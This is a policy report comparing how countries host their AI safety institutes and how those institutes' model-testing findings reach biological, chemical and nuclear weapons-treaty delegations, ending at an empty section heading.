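# Where governments place their AI safety institutes, and whose advice reaches weapons-treaty delegations

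## What AI safety institutes do, and how weapons-treaty delegations get their instructions

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Names vary (the British institute now has "Security" in its title, the American one "Standards"), but the work is much the same. Government scientists test a model, often before its public release, and report on what it can do, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Britain set up its institute in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan.

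A delegation to a weapons treaty is a group of officials, mostly diplomats, who speak for their state at meetings on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They follow instructions that their government agreed beforehand. Most AI safety institutes belong to science, technology or commerce ministries, while most delegates come from foreign and defense ministries. So the people who know how well a model can answer questions about pathogens usually report to different ministers than the people who discuss pathogens in Geneva, though how much this matters is disputed.

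An institute's host ministry is the department that employs its staff, funds it and answers for it to the legislature. As of December 2026, the US center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in the Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. The UK's AI Security Institute is in the Cabinet Office, at the center of government. It moved there from the science department in July 2026 under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

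### Testing a model and reporting on it

An AI safety institute needs access to a model before it can test it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, for example in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before a model's release, assessments after it, and some joint research. The UK institute also relies on companies' consent because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

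A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. In biology, that might be a set of questions about laboratory technique, or a longer exercise in which testers try to get past a model's refusals and then ask specialists whether its answers would work in a laboratory. The most useful result for a weapons treaty is probably *uplift*, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available help. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. Evaluators typically measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only a search engine, setting both the same task, and comparing how they do.

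The methods are still unsettled. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. In a post on measurement science published by NIST, the US center acknowledged that many current evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A diplomat who quotes an uplift figure in a speech may therefore not have room to give the explanation it needs.

Institutes can test a released model more easily when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can then download the model without an agreement. The US center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open models with closed ones on cyber tasks and found that the best recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had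 been six to ten months. This result is about hacking and may not apply to biology. If the gap is similar there, a finding about a closed model is also an early warning of what freely downloadable models will soon be able to do.

Institutes do little of this work alone. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that when the British institute took its present name in 2025, the science department said the institute would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research arm. The department named chemical and biological weapons among the dangers. In October 2026 British ministers announced that the institute was testing the newest models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

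### Three treaties and their meetings

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans states from developing, making, acquiring, passing on, keeping or using biological and toxin weapons. It had 187 members by July 2024, according to CBW Events, which reports from its meetings. The BWC has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their biological activities to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as quoted in the *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Members meet every year in Geneva, but CBW Events noted that the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings had no substantive discussion. A Working Group that the members created in 2022 is addressing seven topics, including scientific and technological developments, which is the obvious place for AI to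 come up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has far more institutional support. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs inspectors and technical staff, its council of 41 member states meets several times a year, and all members meet annually. Many governments keep a permanent representative there, so they send instructions year-round. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has no organization of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna carries out inspections, and the members review the treaty at a conference every five years, with preparatory sessions in between.

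Ahead of the BWC meetings of December 2025, the convention's small secretariat told governments to register every delegate with a formal diplomatic note and submit any working papers by November 21 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Seventh Session of the Working Group*, 2025). The Working Group opened on December 8, and the annual meeting followed on December 15. Delegates could read out a national statement, introduce a working paper or ask for the floor, and academics and campaign groups could attend the public sessions. Because private sessions were for member states only, an institute's scientist who wants to attend one needs a place on a national delegation.

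Few delegation seats go to scientists, at least at the BWC. In UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025) for the annual meeting, most names belong to diplomats already posted to Geneva. Denmark listed a first secretary and an intern. China listed ten people, three of them from its defense ministry. India's delegation of three included a scientist from a defense research establishment, and Ghana's alternate head was a science and technology director from the ministry for those subjects. Brazil listed seventeen people, including staff from the science, health, agriculture and defense ministries. France listed staff from its foreign and armed forces ministries and an adviser from the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister. No entry from Albania to Jamaica names an AI safety institute, but most of those countries don't have one.

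### How a delegation gets its brief

A brief is the set of cleared instructions, speaking lines and background papers that a delegation takes to a meeting. One department, usually the foreign ministry, leads on it. In Britain, a cross-government unit called the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre leads. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives the Secretary of State "primary responsibility" for preparing, conducting and managing US participation in arms-control negotiations, subject to the president's direction.

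Other departments contribute through interagency coordination, which uses committees, task forces and clearances to reach a common position. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 1* (1995) described a system headed by the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, with groups of officials from several departments working below it. For an ordinary treaty meeting, agencies coordinate mostly in writing. The Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976), which adopts State Department rules and which Commerce still posts among its standing orders, lets every interested agency contribute to, comment on or clear the papers and instructions before a delegation leaves Washington. Most agencies have no further role. Helping to write the instructions does not entitle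 an agency to a place on the delegation, and delegates represent the United States rather than the agency that employs them.

Contributing to a document and clearing it are different powers, as the State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) illustrate, though they govern only the department's own offices. The "action office" drafts the document and is responsible for finishing it. An office with a substantial interest has the right to clear the draft. It can dissent, and if the disagreement isn't settled, both the draft and the dissent go to someone senior to the two offices. The drafters must also consult offices that have useful information but whose own responsibilities the decision does not vitally affect. They must pass on any disagreement from these offices, but need not give them a right to clear. The action office may go ahead without an office that delays the document.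 By analogy, an AI safety institute looks much more like a source of useful information than an owner of the policy. It would be consulted, if the rules applied to it at all, and would need to answer quickly.

Suppose an institute had found, on December 1, 2025, that a new model gave untrained people real help with a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The deadline for BWC working papers had passed ten days earlier, and the deadline for registering delegates had also passed. The finding could still have gone into a national statement, but someone in the lead department would have had to hear of it, decide that it should be raised in Geneva, write two or three sentences that a diplomat could defend, and get them cleared within a week or two. New instructions to a US delegation accredited to the UN also needed approval from one of the State Department's most senior officials or from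 its bureau for international organizations, at least under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 5* (1995).

A *tasking* can shorten that path. It is a written instruction, from the president or in a strategy document, that gives an agency a specific job. An institute tasked with reporting biological findings to the foreign ministry would not have to wait for a diplomat to think to ask. Without a tasking, much depends on personal connections.

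Delegations also report back to their capital during and after a meeting. A 1999 State Department record-keeping schedule shows American delegations sending their progress reports to that department. A safety institute elsewhere in government learns that another country disputed its results, or asked a question the institute could have answered, only if someone forwards the report.

### Where the views part

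Much of the disagreement is about whether the host ministry decides who listens to an institute. One reason to think it does is that officials tend to consult people they already meet, and a minister takes an institute's findings to the committees on which that minister sits. NIST names the bodies with which the US center is to coordinate, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The State Department is not named. The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, so this omission proves little about actual contacts, but it suggests whom the drafters had in mind. However, a personal appointment can also give an institute access outside its ministry, though that access may end when the appointee leaves. Until the end of September 2026 the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the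 prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

People also disagree about whether the host ministry decides what an institute may share. A security department routinely handles secrets, so it might find it easier to receive sensitive results and harder to publish them. The US center's duties, by contrast, specify unclassified work. There is some evidence that a host minister can also affect an institute's terms with companies. CDO Magazine reported that the American agreements of 2026 built on earlier ones, which the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce. But some limits would apply under any ministry. A developer that lends an unreleased model will want confidentiality from whoever tests it, and a detailed account of where a model helps with a pathogen is dangerous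 whichever department publishes it.

The remaining dispute is over whether a delegation needs the technical body to be in its own ministry. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State "must have the capacity to provide" the scientific and technological information on which arms-control policy rests. That could be read as a reason to employ AI testers at the State Department, or only to have a reliable way of getting answers from testers elsewhere. The delegation lists support the second reading, because India, Ghana and Brazil all brought technical staff from ministries other than the foreign ministry.

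A written contribution is enough when the delegation only has to state a finding. It is less useful when another delegation challenges the finding during a meeting and asks who took part in the test and what help the comparison group had. The delegate then needs the person who ran the test, either in the room or by phone. A place on the delegation is hard to get under the policy that the Department of Commerce adopted in 1976, because every delegate must be indispensable and, in nearly all cases, able to cover several parts of the subject. A specialist in AI evaluation who knows little else about biological weapons would have trouble meeting that standard, whichever ministry they came from.

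## Where other countries have put their institutes

Most governments that have an AI safety institute put it under a ministry for science, industry, commerce or digital affairs. France is the clearest exception, because a security office that serves the prime minister leads its institute. No government in the table below appears to run its institute from its foreign or defense ministry.

| Country | Body | Founded | Host | Formal role for foreign, defense or intelligence bodies |
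|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (science department until July 2026) | Works with the defense ministry's laboratory |
| United States | CAISSI | Announced November 2023 | Commerce Department, through NIST | Coordinates with defense and intelligence agencies |
| European Union | AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission's digital department | None known |
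| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | February 2024 | Economy ministry and Digital Agency, through a technology agency | Foreign and defense ministries and the National Security Secretariat sit on its council |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital ministry, through a university center | None known |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Science ministry, through a research laboratory | None known |
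| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation and science department | None known |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | None known |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | The secretariat leads it |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single host | None known |
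| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Industry and science department | None known |
| Germany | DE-AISI | June 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | The National Security Council decided to create it |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

For Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia, the table gives the host each government named when it set up the body. Ministry names and reporting lines may have changed since. "None known" doesn't mean "none", because departments often meet under arrangements they don't publish. Kenya is the least certain entry. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) counts it among the countries with an institute, but it is unclear which Kenyan ministry would be responsible for one.

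The ministry responsible for an institute is often a step removed from the people who run the tests. South Korea's institute opened inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and Singapore made a research center at Nanyang Technological University its institute. India planned a hub under its electronics ministry, with universities and other partners doing much of the research. Scientists in these places answer first to a laboratory or university, and then to a ministry that deals mainly with technology. A diplomat who wanted one of their results would probably have to go through that ministry.

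### France: a security secretariat in the lead

The French government announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025. According to Indiplomacy, two offices run it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which is part of the economy ministry.

INESIA's mission is to bring together bodies that already existed, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Its four members are LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government unit that analyzes digital platforms. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language processing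 and robotics (LNE, 2025). Only ANSSI belongs to the secretariat, so INESIA is a group of laboratories chaired by a security office. None of the four specializes in biological or chemical weapons, so they would presumably need outside help to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work.

The secretariat connects INESIA with other ministries. It prepares the meetings of France's defense and national security council, which the president chairs and the foreign and armed forces ministers attend. One of its directorates handles international, strategic and technological affairs. The chairman of the National Assembly's defense committee told a hearing in May 2026 that this directorate follows the world's main crises and coordinates the ministries' thinking on strategic change, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026). An INESIA finding about weapons could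 therefore reach the foreign ministry through an office that routinely deals with that ministry.

France's delegation to the BWC annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025 included an adviser from the secretariat, the office that leads INESIA. But the secretariat dealt with weapons proliferation long before INESIA existed, and might well have sent the same adviser anyway. The list of participants also doesn't show whether the adviser had seen any AI test results.

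### Japan: a technology host with a wide council

Japan launched its institute on February 14, 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. Judged only by its host, the institute fits the common pattern. The agency, since renamed the Innovation Platform Agency, still houses the institute's secretariat and answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

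Japan differs in having a council above its institute. A J-AISI presentation (2026) describes the structure as of July 2026. The Cabinet Office leads the council, which reviews government policy on AI safety. The institute's director chairs a steering committee, which assesses the institute's projects and reports to the council on plans and results. The secretariat does the daily work, with teams for planning, for evaluation and research, and for security.

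The council's members include the foreign ministry, the defense ministry, the National Security Secretariat, the National Cybersecurity Office and the National Police Agency. The Digital Agency, the Cabinet Office's science secretariat and the ministries for the economy, internal affairs, education and science, health, agriculture, and land and transport also belong. Five technical organizations take part too. The foreign, defense and national security bodies were already on the list that J-AISI (2024) published in June 2024. The ministries for health, agriculture, and land and transport joined later. The health and agriculture ministries could matter for biology because they deal with human and animal disease.

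So Japan's foreign ministry has a standing way to learn what the institute is doing without hosting it, but it may not hear much about weapons. J-AISI describes its role as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely. Its main products are guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find flaws, managing data quality, and handling AI incidents at companies. Its working group on evaluation has subgroups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. The 2026 presentation mentions no tests of weapons uplift. A Japanese diplomat preparing for the BWC could therefore have an excellent connection to the institute and still get little from it to use in a speech.

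A separate report from J-AISI compares how four jurisdictions connect policy with technical work. It describes Britain, whose institute was then in the science department, as trying to unify policy and technical decisions within one ministry. For the United States, it lists the State Department, Commerce and NIST as joint promoters of the work, although NIST doesn't name the State Department among the bodies the US center is to coordinate with. J-AISI may have included the State Department because it helped start the international network of institutes, which foreign partners would have seen at first hand.

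### Regulators as hosts: the EU and Germany

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, its digital department. The office began with five units, covering AI safety, regulation and compliance, research and robotics, innovation policy, and the use of AI for public benefit. It also had posts for a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Unlike the national institutes, it enforces legal duties, which the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can therefore demand information that the British institute has to request.

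The EU AI Office has a looser connection to weapons diplomacy. It is part of the Commission, while the diplomats who represent the EU at treaty meetings work for the separate European External Action Service. The AI Office has nonetheless briefed BWC members, which shows that a technology department can brief treaty members. But unlike a national institute's remit, its remit is limited by the fact that national security remains the responsibility of each member state (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market and by harms that can spread at scale, rather than by how exposed any one country is.

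That gap is part of the German case for a national institute. On June 8, 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create one. The chancellor chairs the council, a cabinet committee that pools security expertise from across the departments, according to the German Federal Government's *The National Security Council*. The foreign and defense ministers sit on it, so they had a say in founding the institute, though Invest in Berlin reports that the digital and interior ministries set it up. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) described the institute's tasks as assessing AI risks and reviewing laws for use in a crisis, and added that the government wanted more exchange with other states.

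For now the institute is mostly an arrangement between two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and other networks, covers safety. The government announced on August 31 that this first phase would be in Berlin. Pralle and colleagues cite reports that the government wanted the institute close to the ministries, and they think this location suits a body that will advise at short notice and may handle classified material. The institute's long-term location and legal form are undecided.

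The two agencies both have enforcement powers, so a developer might fear that a weakness it revealed voluntarily to the institute would end up in a regulatory case. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share general findings with the two agencies and keep information about individual developers to itself. For this problem, the host's legal powers matter more than its policy area. A technology ministry that also regulates could find it harder to get early access to a model than a security ministry that doesn't regulate, although security ministries may worry developers for other reasons.

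Germany has also argued openly about who should host its institute. Bitkom, an association of digital companies, wanted the digital ministry to lead. Its *AI Security Institute* (2026) argued that one clear lead would cut the time spent on coordination and let the institute decide quickly. Bitkom proposed involving other relevant bodies, such as the chancellery and the interior and defense ministries, but did not include the foreign ministry among its examples. Even with the digital ministry in the lead, Bitkom wanted a law that would open the way, in the medium term, for the institute to use classified information.

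Under other German proposals, the institute would write regular assessments for the whole federal government and study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as hacking. If the government adopted both ideas, the foreign ministry would receive findings relevant to weapons treaties without hosting the institute or requesting them. But the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, so the weapons work may come later or stay small.

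### China: a network that faces outward

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* describes its founders as a coalition of universities, research institutes, AI laboratories and think tanks. They announced it to a foreign audience at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

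Much of the evidence suggests that the founders of China's association built it to speak for the country abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the association's website describes it as "representing China". Other governments had left China out of their network of institutes at the start, and DigiChina describes the association as China's way to take part. Its later events fit that reading. In July 2026, during an international AI conference in Shanghai, it organized a closed-door dialogue on testing, standards and cooperation. The co-hosts included a center for international security and strategy at Tsinghua University and an academy that studies China's relations with the wider world (Tsinghua AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026).

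Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that authorities elsewhere in the Chinese state had begun building a benchmark, a standard set of tests, to deal with problems such as data leaks and false answers. These problems mostly concern ordinary products rather than weapons. Although the association's role is outward-facing, its members include laboratories with the skill to test models themselves. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the association has leading experts but is likely to struggle to turn their ambitions into influence.

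It is harder to say whose position the association can express. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the association, the internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the ministries for state and public security, and the armed forces. It finds that none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. A foreign institute can have a useful technical conversation with the association, but it can't assume that the Chinese government will stand behind what the association says. China's treaty delegations seem to draw on other people, such as the defense officials China sent to the BWC meeting in December 2025.

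### The international network of institutes

The institutes also meet through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States started. The US Commerce and State Departments jointly hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, so the US foreign ministry was present from the beginning. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Germany isn't listed either, though Pralle and colleagues read its joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it intends to join.

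In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the American and British institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names, which probably made it awkward to keep the word in the network's name.

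The new name describes the work fairly well, since the network's meetings are for people who test models. The San Diego meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning research conference, and included technical workshops on how to evaluate models. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another such conference, with people from companies and civil society. The network has also published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST announced. J-AISI describes a routine of technical workshops, bilateral talks and meetings between the institutes' directors. Official accounts mostly name countries and institutes, not ministries, so it is hard to tell how often diplomats attend. A foreign ministry can still be involved without attending every session, and Japan's could hear about the network through the council.

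No treaty body belongs to the network, which is made up of governments and has no obvious place for the OPCW or the BWC's secretariat. J-AISI lists a UN summit on the future among its international events, but that meeting covered a wide range of global issues and was not a weapons negotiation. Members can also deal with treaty bodies on their own, as the EU AI Office did when it briefed BWC members. The network's most useful contribution to a treaty meeting might be indirect. If several institutes measured uplift the same way, delegations from different countries could at least discuss the same measurement.

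### What so few cases can support

The exceptions show that governments are not limited to choosing between a science ministry and a security ministry. Japan's institute has a technology body as its host and a council that includes diplomats. In France, a security office directs laboratories that mostly belong to other parts of the state, and Germany divides the job between two ministries. Japan's example is enough to show that, at least on paper, a foreign ministry's access does not have to come through the host.

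It is much harder to establish whether any of these arrangements gets more findings to delegations. The table has only thirteen entries, and one is nearly blank. Governments rarely publish the brief that a delegation carries, so for most of the thirteen, outsiders cannot check whether it included the institute's findings. The institutes also do different work. If Japan's delegation never cited an uplift test, that might be because its institute had not run one, rather than because of the ministry that hosts it.

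Governments didn't choose their hosts at random. France already had a strong secretariat for coordinating security policy, and it placed its new institute, INESIA, there. If French delegations turned out to be unusually well informed about AI, the reason might be INESIA's host, or it might be a habit of coordination that France had decades before language models were tested. A government that worries about weapons is more likely both to choose a security body as host and to brief its diplomats well, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other.

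India's AI safety institute is under the electronics ministry, but the country's BWC delegation in December 2025 included a scientist from a defense research establishment. Technical people can reach a delegation by routes unrelated to an AI institute. The scientist may or may not have known much about AI.

A better test would follow one institute as it changed hosts, because the country, the staff and much of the work would stay the same. Britain's institute is the only such case so far, and by December 2026 it had spent less than five months in the Cabinet Office.

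## The case for a science or commerce ministry

Supporters of a science or commerce host have mostly made their case piecemeal, in letters, interviews and short policy papers. They argue that a government that can't force companies to hand over unreleased models depends on their goodwill, and that companies will show more to an agency that neither fines them nor gathers intelligence. Testing a model is also a form of measurement, they say, which civilian laboratories have done for over a century, and those laboratories can hire scientists faster and let them publish. They add that most uses of AI are civilian, so the tests should serve hospitals and banks as well as armies, and that foreign governments will accept a result from a standards body more readily than one from a defense ministry.

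Placing the institute in a science or commerce ministry has had broad support in the United States. In a letter, ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, asked congressional leaders to establish the institute within NIST by law. More than sixty organizations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir. When the Commerce Secretary kept the renamed center at NIST in 2025, ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the letter's signatories were asking for the institute at NIST to be made permanent, not choosing between NIST and the Pentagon.

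### Why developers cooperate

The argument relies on trust between companies and the agency. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director until the end of 2024, said in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) that NIST had worked with companies for decades and had "a pretty seamless relationship with them". Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) called for a government center where companies could voluntarily have experts check their models.

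Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, said at a think-tank event that developers were "eager to work with us" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Her first reason was that companies want to get safety right, because a serious accident could hold back the whole industry. Her second was that the institute could bring them expertise from elsewhere in government, such as the defense and intelligence agencies' knowledge of hacking. The second reason complicates the case for a science or commerce ministry, because it makes the security agencies part of the institute's appeal to companies. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, similarly attributes the institutes' usefulness to national security information that AI companies don't have.

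The agreements of May 2026 also suggest that developers tolerate security officials. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests they trust the testers. An interagency group called TRAINS gives regular feedback on the tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency among the group's founding members.

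Similar evidence comes from Britain. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the UK institute's interim director in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the institute, and the companies' documents for major 2026 models list several weaknesses the institute found.

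Some developers also deal directly with security departments. Transformer mentions a supercomputing agreement between the Energy Department and AI companies. The Slop, a minor site whose reporting needs confirmation, described Pentagon agreements with seven AI companies in spring 2026 to run their systems on classified military networks. The agreements left out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. These deals don't prove that companies would accept the Pentagon as their main tester, because supplying a model is different from letting the customer look for its faults. But they make it hard to argue that companies avoid security departments on principle.

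Companies may also cooperate because of government pressure. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggested that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. By July 2026 the pressure was more obvious. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described threats of export controls and concluded that AI companies needed to keep the government happy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless called his company's talks with the government "a very productive process". The May agreements came before the export controls on Anthropic's models, so those controls can't explain why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed. But a company's public praise for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence when refusing to take part might harm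 the company.

The American host also has some ties to regulation. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, but the Commerce Department controls exports, and Transformer notes that Commerce formally made the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Developers could therefore hesitate to reveal a model's faults to Commerce, as they might with the two regulators behind Germany's institute.

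Developers seem willing to let security specialists take part in tests when a civilian body makes the agreement and manages the relationship. But nobody has shown that developers would refuse the same tests if a security body were in charge.

### Measurement as a civilian craft

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the most direct argument from measurement. It proposes testing companies' models in a secure computing facility cut off from outside networks, and says the US center must run the tests, including those for weapons and hacking. It argues that because NIST is the agency responsible for standards and measurement, the center has the technical authority to design tests that measure what they are supposed to.

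NIST has a long record of this work. Brookings notes that since 2017 it has tested facial recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* uses NIST's encryption standards as its model for AI safety benchmarks. Kelly pointed to NIST's Nobel prizes and argued that research, testing and guidance should inform one another, which is easier when one agency does all three.

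Facial recognition is easier to test than weapons uplift, though. The tester already knows who is in each photograph, and a developer whose program ranks first can advertise the result. Testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on specialists' judgment, and a high score reflects badly on the developer. Measurement scientists can design the comparison, choose the sample and report the uncertainty, but they will still need people who know how weapons programs fail, many of whom work for defense and energy departments. Kelly's institute drew on outside departments for this reason. The premise supports giving a standards body control of the method, but it doesn't show that such a body can do the work alone.

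### Hiring and publishing

While the American and British institutes were in civilian ministries, both attracted prominent researchers. Araujo and colleagues name Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, at the US institute, and Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on debate between AI systems, at the British one. They link the institutes' success in recruiting to their technical focus. William Phillips, a Nobel laureate at NIST, told Bloomberg Government that its style of research fell between a university's and a company's, and that managers were willing to support work that might not produce results for a long time.

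Commerce has made a few famous hires, but federal hiring rules make it hard for the department to recruit and keep technical staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers there earn five times the cap or more. The paper proposes a federally funded research center, which a private organization runs for a department under a long-term contract and which can recruit more like a company.

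That proposal weakens the recruitment argument for Commerce. Commerce sponsors one such center, among the smallest in the country, while the Defense and Energy departments have drawn on more than two dozen. The security departments therefore already have more ways to hire flexibly. They would probably need more security clearances, which can delay a new employee's start, but Commerce would need some too. The federation compares government with industry, and it is hard to find a published argument that Commerce hires AI researchers faster than the Pentagon or the Energy Department.

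Money also matters. According to Transformer, the British institute had almost six times the funding of the US center and more than three times the staff. Both belonged to civilian ministries at the time, so the type of ministry can't explain the difference.

A government laboratory that lets its researchers publish could compete with universities for leading researchers in industry. The federation says that many of them have looked for university posts, despite far lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. But a civilian ministry can't guarantee the freedom to publish, because political leaders can withdraw it. The US center was still at NIST in June 2026 when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

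### Civilian uses and the British science department

Most AI use is civilian. Kelly's institute had a consortium of 280 companies and other organizations, including some from health care and financial services. Bloomberg Government reported that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, liked that NIST "provides services for all entities of government". If the center belonged to the armed forces, hospitals might reasonably doubt that it would put their needs first.

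Yet an AI safety institute doesn't deal with most uses of AI. Araujo and colleagues found that the early institutes left most AI policy to other agencies and concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. The public's use of AI is therefore a poor guide to who should test whether a model can help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. The premise is stronger for flaws that affect everyone. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards could help a weapon maker or expose a hospital's patient records, and a civilian host has more reason to tell the hospital.

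Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department (DSIT) in July 2026. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, defended the department in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She argued that it could consider AI "in the round", alongside other emerging technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's digital strategy. The new AI minister's responsibilities are split between two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which builds public digital services.

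Dunlop was writing about AI policy as a whole, but the point also applies to some extent to weapons treaties. BWC members discuss scientific and technological developments together. How much a model helps someone make a pathogen depends partly on what laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA they can get, and a science department is more likely than a security office to follow all three. However, Dunlop concedes that the department at first struggled to influence the rest of government. Its broad understanding of biotechnology is of limited use to diplomats if it can't get its advice into their brief.

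Others defended the department mainly because moving its work would be disruptive. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Security Institute, said such reorganizations "basically distract departments for a year", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Matt Clifford, who had advised two prime ministers on AI, called the plan a big mistake. The heads of techUK and the Startup Coalition, two industry groups, warned that it would slow the institute's work. These arguments apply to moving an institute out of any ministry, so now that the British institute is in the Cabinet Office, they would count against moving it back.

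### Whether foreign governments would believe the tests

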